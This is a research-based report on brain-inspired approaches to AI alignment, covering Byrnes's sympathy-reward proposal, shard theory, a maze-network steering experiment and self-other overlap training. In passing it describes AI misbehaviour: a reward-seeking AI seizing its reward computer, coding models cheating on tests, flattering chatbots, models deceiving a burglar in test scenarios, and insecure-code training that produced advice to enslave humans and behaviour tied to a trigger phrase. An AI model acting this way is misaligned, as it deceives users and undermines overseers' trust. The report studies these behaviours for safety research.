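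He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything, work out what to do about the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and tell people even when they didn't want to hear it. This is his favourite plan, though he also writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, an AI that simply wanted to be a helpful assistant would probably flatter people, because most people don't find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they're wrong.

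### Who counts as a person, and what power does

Even a kind AI has to recognise whom to be kind to. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices, gaits and soft touch, which reliably lead them to care about their families but not about bacteria. An AI could wrongly ignore people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes replies that developers can already build good detectors for faces and speech. He would tune these detectors to people rather than animals, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect the animals.

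Byrnes describes another problem that better detectors wouldn't fix. Sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant, so people have a motive to stop seeing the sufferer as someone like themselves. A commuter who walks past a homeless man every day may stop noticing him, even though she can recognise faces normally. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive.

Byrnes spent longer on whether decency survives a great imbalance of power, and he presented the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist concludes that his honesty depends on the risk of getting caught. A superintelligence could lie without that risk, or could rewire people's brains to adore it.

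The optimist replies that Byrnes mostly fears failing to be an honest person, since he dreads being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet is hardly bothered by annoying people with an honest disagreement. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon hero, and they can't win a cartoon hero's approval by brainwashing him.

The pessimist replies that people tend to start behaving badly when they have nobody to answer to. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still needed the cooperation of ministers, voters and much larger neighbouring countries, so his example is weak evidence of how a ruler whom nobody could resist would behave. Byrnes concludes that decency can survive extreme power, though not automatically, and that the desire-first route is his best guess at how to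 achieve this. His conclusion seems fair as a claim about what is possible, but it gives little reason to expect a first attempt to work.

Another researcher raised a separate doubt in an online discussion with Byrnes. Human limits may be part of what makes people trustworthy, so a mind with the same design and ten times the resources might not be trustworthy. A man who keeps every promise partly because he can't calculate which ones are safe to break might behave differently if he could. Byrnes replied that remarkably talented inventors don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else, and he didn't see why more talent would change that. However, even the most talented inventor forgets things and needs sleep, so comparisons between people are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Byrnes suspected that they both thought more research was needed and differed mainly in tone.

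### A threat to prepare for

Cvitkovic and Byrnes both hope that copying parts of the brain will make AI safer, but Byrnes regards brain-like AGI itself mainly as a threat. He compares himself to an earthquake safety worker, who doesn't have to like earthquakes. In the interview, Shapira put Byrnes's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and Byrnes said he didn't yet have a viable plan to prevent one.

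Byrnes also works differently from Cvitkovic, who wants new instruments. Byrnes has built his theory from published experiments and from what computer scientists know about learning algorithms. This has given him a fairly specific proposal but leaves him short of data. To build his AI, developers would need a way to find the concepts inside it that correspond to human emotions. A detailed model of human emotions would help, but Byrnes says nobody has one. He thinks a complete wiring map of a human brain might make one possible, with a great deal of work to interpret it. Such a map would require the kind of tools Cvitkovic wants to build.

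### The forecast about language models

Byrnes's work matters most if powerful AI turns out to be brain-like. In April 2023 he forecast in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that large language models (LLMs) would stop improving before they could radically change the world. He kept his reasons private because they might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner if they were right.

In June 2026 he added a note saying he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but chess programs still aren't going to take over the world. His revised view is that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at other, essential things.

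The mathematical results since then count against the original forecast. In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) called them extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* But he doubted that LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, since their speed would then have produced a flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released work on 372 problems, including a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for all sorts of further work. Gowers's conclusion may still be correct, but a lack of results is no longer evidence for it.

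In his proposal, Byrnes mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as something people might ask a brain-like AGI to solve. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, but without any brain-like AGI. Byrnes also told Shapira he thought AI was very unlikely to be doing Nobel-worthy research in 2027. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but the proof is already of about that standard.

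Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who respond to each AI advance by naming something else that AI can't do yet. He doesn't mention Byrnes, who is hardly complacent about AI, but the complaint partly fits Byrnes's revised forecast. That forecast would be hard to refute without a list of things LLMs will always be bad at. Byrnes has named one, inventing a fundamentally new kind of AI, and an LLM that did this would clearly prove him wrong.

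In his latest statement, *My AGI safety research* (4 December), Byrnes (2026) still holds that the brain's main learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He labels that section as copied from the previous year with minor updates, so it probably isn't a considered response to the autumn's results. He has guessed elsewhere that the next kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could easily be sooner or later.

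Marblestone writes that if LLMs turn out to be enough, we can't learn much about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain. That seems slightly too strong, because developers already train chatbots on human approval, and the chatbots flatter people, which is what Byrnes expects from the person-first route.

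## Shard theory and the dispute over transfer to machine learning

Byrnes studies which rewards the genome builds in, while Quintin Pope and Alex Turner focus more on what happens after a reward arrives. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays that began that July, treats a person's values as a collection of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. On this view, there need not be a single goal behind a person's values.

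### How a smile becomes a friendship

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, explains the idea with an example of a friendship forming. Suppose a new student sits next to a classmate at lunch and tells him a joke. His smile sets off an innate reward in her brain. Her brain then works out which recent thoughts led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and strengthens them. "Sit with him" and "tell a joke" will now come to mind more easily in similar situations. After a few weeks, just seeing him is enough to make her go over to him, and she has formed a friendship shard.

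A stripped-down version of the reinforcement learning that developers use shows how this could work. Let w be the strength of the influence, which is active only when the classmate is in sight. The chance p that she joins him is 1 / (1 + e^−w). If she joins him and gets a reward r,

w ← w + r(1 − p)

Each smile is worth 1, and the table shows what happens if she joins him four times.

| Lunch | Strength before (w) | Chance she joins him (p) | Strength after |
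|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 71% | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 76% | 1.41 |

On days he is away, the influence is inactive, and she is no more likely to choose that table than she was at the start.

Shards can also conflict. The night before an exam, the student ignores her friend's text and keeps revising, but when he knocks on the door she goes out with him. According to shard theory, his face activates the friendship shard more strongly than his name on a screen does. CHAI says the theory accounts for a range of human quirks in this way. However, psychologists already knew that people find it harder to resist what is in front of them, and explaining a known quirk is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting a new one.

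### Why a trained system need not want reward

In the formula, the reward changes w, but w does not represent a prediction of reward or a desire for it. The student goes to the table because her friend is there, and w would not make her take a pill that gave the same pleasure without him.

Turner generalized from this in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training doesn't produce reward optimizers by default. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be one if it preferred the reward alone to the pizza alone. This matters for safety because an AI that wanted reward for its own sake would have a reason to seize the computer that issues the reward.

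Turner's claim is narrower than his essay's title suggests. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's tendencies directly, as the formula adjusts w. Other systems predict reward and plan how to get it. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches possible future moves for those most likely to win, and winning is what its reward measures. Brains also predict reward, as the dopamine recordings show, and people make plans, and some do take the pill. Turner's argument is therefore stronger for a simple trained network than for a person.

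When coding models cheat on their tests, that doesn't settle whether Turner is wrong, because a model that has learned to make tests pass will cheat whether or not it also aims for a high score. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to separate passing the tests from scoring well, for example by telling the model that passing will no longer raise its score.

### How much depends on the innate circuits

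Pope and Turner agree with Byrnes that the genome can't encode a value like "be loyal to this friend" directly in the cortex, but they disagree with him about how much the details of the innate machinery matter. In shard theory, fairly simple reward circuits start the process of value formation, and a person's values then depend heavily on what she was doing and thinking when she was rewarded. Byrnes expects the innate part to be large and specific, and in his model Thought Assessors continually link learned ideas to it.

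If Pope and Turner are right, developers should think hard about the situations in which a system earns its early rewards, because the first shards will influence what it does next and so what it learns later. But if Byrnes is right, choosing those situations carefully won't make up for a lack of the right drives.

Psychopathy gives some support to Byrnes's view. Many people with psychopathic traits grew up among smiling relatives and classmates, as other children do, and still care little about anyone's distress. Twin studies also support his view, since identical twins tend to be more alike in personality than fraternal twins. A shard theorist could reply that genes adjust the strength of a few simple rewards, and that small differences grow over a lifetime. That may well be true, but it would mean that the details of the reward circuits matter a good deal.

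### The mouse in the maze

Nobody can edit the friendship in the student's brain, but researchers can make a similar edit to a small neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt, which Turner supervised. The network steers a mouse through a maze to find cheese. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in a block of 25 squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze and watched where the mouse went.

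They collected about 5,000 mazes containing a fork, with the cheese one way and the top-right corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A formula that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time.

The mouse was more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that only wanted to reach cheese in as few steps as possible would ignore straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The mouse's attraction to nearby cheese looks more like the example of the friend at the door.

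The team then looked at the 32,768 numbers the network produces about halfway through its calculation. These are arranged in 128 grids, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers set one number in one of those grids to +5.5, as if there were cheese at that point. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

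They also copied all 11 grids from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the grids mostly carry the cheese's location, plus a little other information. The researchers couldn't send the mouse everywhere, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of their edits, so they evidently hadn't found all the relevant parts of the network.

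Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. Their results are good evidence that training on one reward can leave a system with two separate tendencies. It's less clear that these are two goals, because a single goal that weighed the cheese against the corner by distance would produce much of the same behaviour. The network also has only 3.5 million parameters and almost certainly no concept of reward, so the results can't show what a system that understood reward would want.

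### From cheese to chatbots

Turner and other researchers soon tried a similar method on language models. They recorded a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activity while it generated other text. This shifted the tone of the text without any further training. The method has been useful, but its success doesn't show that a model's behaviour comes from shards, since researchers can change a model's behaviour without knowing what produces it.

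A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks in terms of shard theory how rewarding a model during training for pursuing a goal in one scenario changes its tendency to pursue that goal in another. According to shard theory, the answer depends on which contexts activate each shard, but the theory has no formula for predicting those contexts.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave a language model extra training on code with hidden security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the holes appeared in training only after a particular trigger phrase, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only after that phrase. Shard theory can describe both results in terms of broad and narrow contexts, but few people would have used it to predict that training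 on insecure code would change behaviour in unrelated conversations.

### The case for transfer

Shard theory was always partly about machines. In a 2023 episode with Pope, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP introduced it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the two have enough in common, whatever produces values in people might also produce them in an AI system, which the report calls transfer.

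The LessWrong post *Neuroscience and Alignment* makes the boldest argument for transfer. Like Cvitkovic, it treats the brain as a working example of an aligned system. It compares the study of values with two other strategies, corrigibility and control. Corrigibility means making an AI accept correction and shutdown. Theorists usually work this out for an idealised agent and must then find a way to build it into a neural network, which could be as hard as writing an AGI from scratch. Control means keeping an AI from doing harm whatever its goals, which requires people to predict inherently unpredictable systems. By contrast, the post argues, brains and artificial neural networks rest on the same basic principles, so an insight about one has a good chance of working in the other.

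In the comments, the author adds that an account of values only needs to cover machine learning systems and human brains, not every kind of mind. If no account covers both, because nothing in the AI corresponds to what people call values, then the AI certainly doesn't share ours.

This is a strong point against the view that developers can put human values into an AI without asking what those values are. But one commenter reasonably suggested that researchers could instead look inside an AI system for whatever plays the part of values there, and then steer it with human preferences. They wouldn't need a theory that also covered the brain, and requiring one might make the job harder. The author replied that this treats the AI as a machine with knobs, one setting of which gives human values. If alignment turns out to be hard, there may be no such setting, and developers will have to change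 how they train the system. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that they can learn from neuroscience what to change.

Another reader asked whether anyone knows that brains and artificial networks share basic principles. The author replied, much more modestly than in the post, that it would not be surprising if the brain worked for the same reasons neural networks do. The match between dopamine and the computer scientists' equation is better evidence of shared principles, but that equation describes how an animal learns from reward and doesn't explain which rewards make it kind.

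Researchers would also have to recognise a value when they saw it. A commenter complained that the post confuses the hope that values will be visible to anyone who studies the brain closely enough with the hope that researchers could separate them out once they had decided what to look for. The maze experiment shows why the difference matters. Mini and colleagues could find the cheese grids because they knew where the cheese was, but nobody knows what pattern of activity to look for when the value is justice, in a brain or in a network. A network is at least easier to search, because researchers can read and change every number in it.

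### The puddle and the hole

One objection in the comments is that moral reasoning in the brain is aligned with human values "in the same way a puddle is aligned with the shape of the hole". On this view, social pressure and biological limits, such as being unable to double the size of one's own brain, hold a person's values in place throughout life. The same decision-making algorithms might produce different values in a brain 357 times larger.

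The author replied that most people would still keep the drive not to kill their friends and family for the sake of meaningless squiggles. The author added that finding out which conditions hold values in place is a technical problem that doesn't require anyone to define justice. Both replies are fair, but in the second the author accepts most of the objection. If people's surroundings help hold their values in place, a developer who copies only the brain's mechanism has copied only part of what makes people decent.

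An AI system's surroundings are very different from a child's. A child spends years smaller and weaker than the people around her, and has to get along with the same few of them every day. Like them, she feels hunger and pain. A chatbot has no body, and it may talk to a million strangers in a day.

Children and language models also learn in a different order. Innate rewards act on a child before she can speak, whereas a language model has already learned from text to imitate both good and bad people by the time it receives its first reward. Reward therefore probably selects among characters the model can already play more than it creates a new one. This makes shard theory harder to apply directly to language models, because the theory gives early rewards a large role in forming values. However, people also learn many of their values from stories and arguments, and a model's training text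 contains far more of these than any child encounters.

The history of AI gives another reason for doubt. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped invent the equation later found to match dopamine activity, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computing power keep beating systems built on ideas about how people think. Chess programmers who tried to encode grandmasters' understanding lost to those whose programs searched more positions. Neural networks did begin as a rough imitation of brain cells, but developers have improved them mostly by making them larger and giving them more data, with little further help from neuroscience.

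Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the article in which Marblestone explains Byrnes's model, takes its title from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Marblestone hopes neuroscience will help most with the steering subsystem and its rewards. This is a good but partial answer to Sutton. More computing power would have made the boat in CoastRunners better at circling its lagoon, but would not have made it race. That shows only that somebody has to choose the reward well, and copying the brain is one of several ways to do so.

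### A direct test: self-other overlap

AE Studio, the company that moved from brain-computer interfaces to alignment, has tried to apply a finding about empathy to language models. Seeing someone else in pain activates some of the same brain areas as being in pain oneself. In people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, the two responses are more alike than usual in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, while in people with psychopathic traits they are less alike. These are correlations, so they don't show that the overlap makes people kinder.

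Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, built the overlap in directly. They gave a model pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

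penalty = average of (self − other)²

If two of the numbers were 0.8 and 0.2 for the model itself and 0.4 and 0.6 for Bob, the penalty would be (0.16 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.16, a calculation that does not involve honesty.

In the test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. In another test, with a story about a treasure hunt, all three models deceived Bob almost every time before the training.

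| Model | Deceptive at first | When asked to be honest | After overlap training | Treasure hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The two larger models dropped about 0.4 points on a ten-point benchmark of general ability. An earlier workshop abstract, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reported that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate probably depends on details of the set-up.

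These are large effects from about an hour of training, and the treasure hunt result for the larger models is impressive. But the models may have learned something simpler than honesty. In every case, the honest answer to Bob is also the answer the model would give itself. If Bob instead wanted only the cheap lamp, to read by, a model that treated his wishes as its own might send him to the wrong room. Carauleanu and colleagues found that the models could still tell when Bob had a different belief about where something was, with at least 95% accuracy, but they didn't test whether the models could tell when he had different wishes.

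Gemma's deception fell sharply, but the team's first measure of overlap across the network didn't change. The team found an increase in overlap only when they looked at another set of layers.

The team ran a second experiment with two simple agents in a simulated space. One agent knew where the goal was and earned reward for luring the other to a fake goal. Overlap training made it behave almost like an agent with no reason to deceive. But in this experiment, "self" meant that the other agent was out of view and "other" meant that it was nearby. An agent that responds the same way in both cases may be ignoring the other agent, which would stop the deception without any empathy.

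The human brain probably also has some way to keep the overlap from being unlearned. If the student sees her friend bite into a cake and her brain treats the bite as her own, she should expect sugar. When none arrives, the prediction error is negative, and she should gradually learn to distinguish his bites from hers. Yet people continue to feel empathy for their friends. AE Studio's method copies the overlap without any such protection, so later training might remove the overlap. A more capable AI might also notice that its interests differ from the user's and act on that difference.

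Unlike training on human approval, the method doesn't reward answers for looking honest, so it gives a model less reason to learn to fake honesty. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were simple and proposed testing models that hide their intentions over long periods. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, criticise the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. In their alternative, an AI uses its own way of choosing actions to infer which things around it are agents and what they want. They tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. A system that started from an agent trained to collect food watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. It learned to imitate the real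 agent and disregard the decoy. This is a neat result on a very small problem, but so far the system only works out what another agent wants, which it could do without caring about those aims. Kuhn and colleagues leave combining the other agent's aims with the system's own to future work.

### Learning from brain recordings

Patrick Mineault and colleagues reviewed a wider range of ideas in their 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. One is to infer the brain's rewards and its loss functions, which are the penalties that its learning reduces. Researchers could then train an AI on something similar without copying the brain's wiring. Inferring them is difficult because many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, as wanting the coin and wanting to go right did in CoinRun. Recordings of the steering subsystem would help narrow the options, which is another reason to want better tools.

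Another idea is to train AI systems directly on brain data, so that their internal activity resembles a brain's. Researchers have done this with recordings from the visual areas of mice and monkeys, and the resulting networks were harder to fool with subtly altered pictures. This is evidence of transfer, but only in vision, where everyone agrees on the right answer. A recording of somebody making a moral choice also reflects their tiredness and prejudices, and nothing in the training separates the parts worth keeping from the rest.

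In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues similarly warn against copying everything about the brain, because people can be cruel as well as kind. Like the writer in The Transmitter, they would copy only what makes people safe, which again requires knowing which mechanisms do that.
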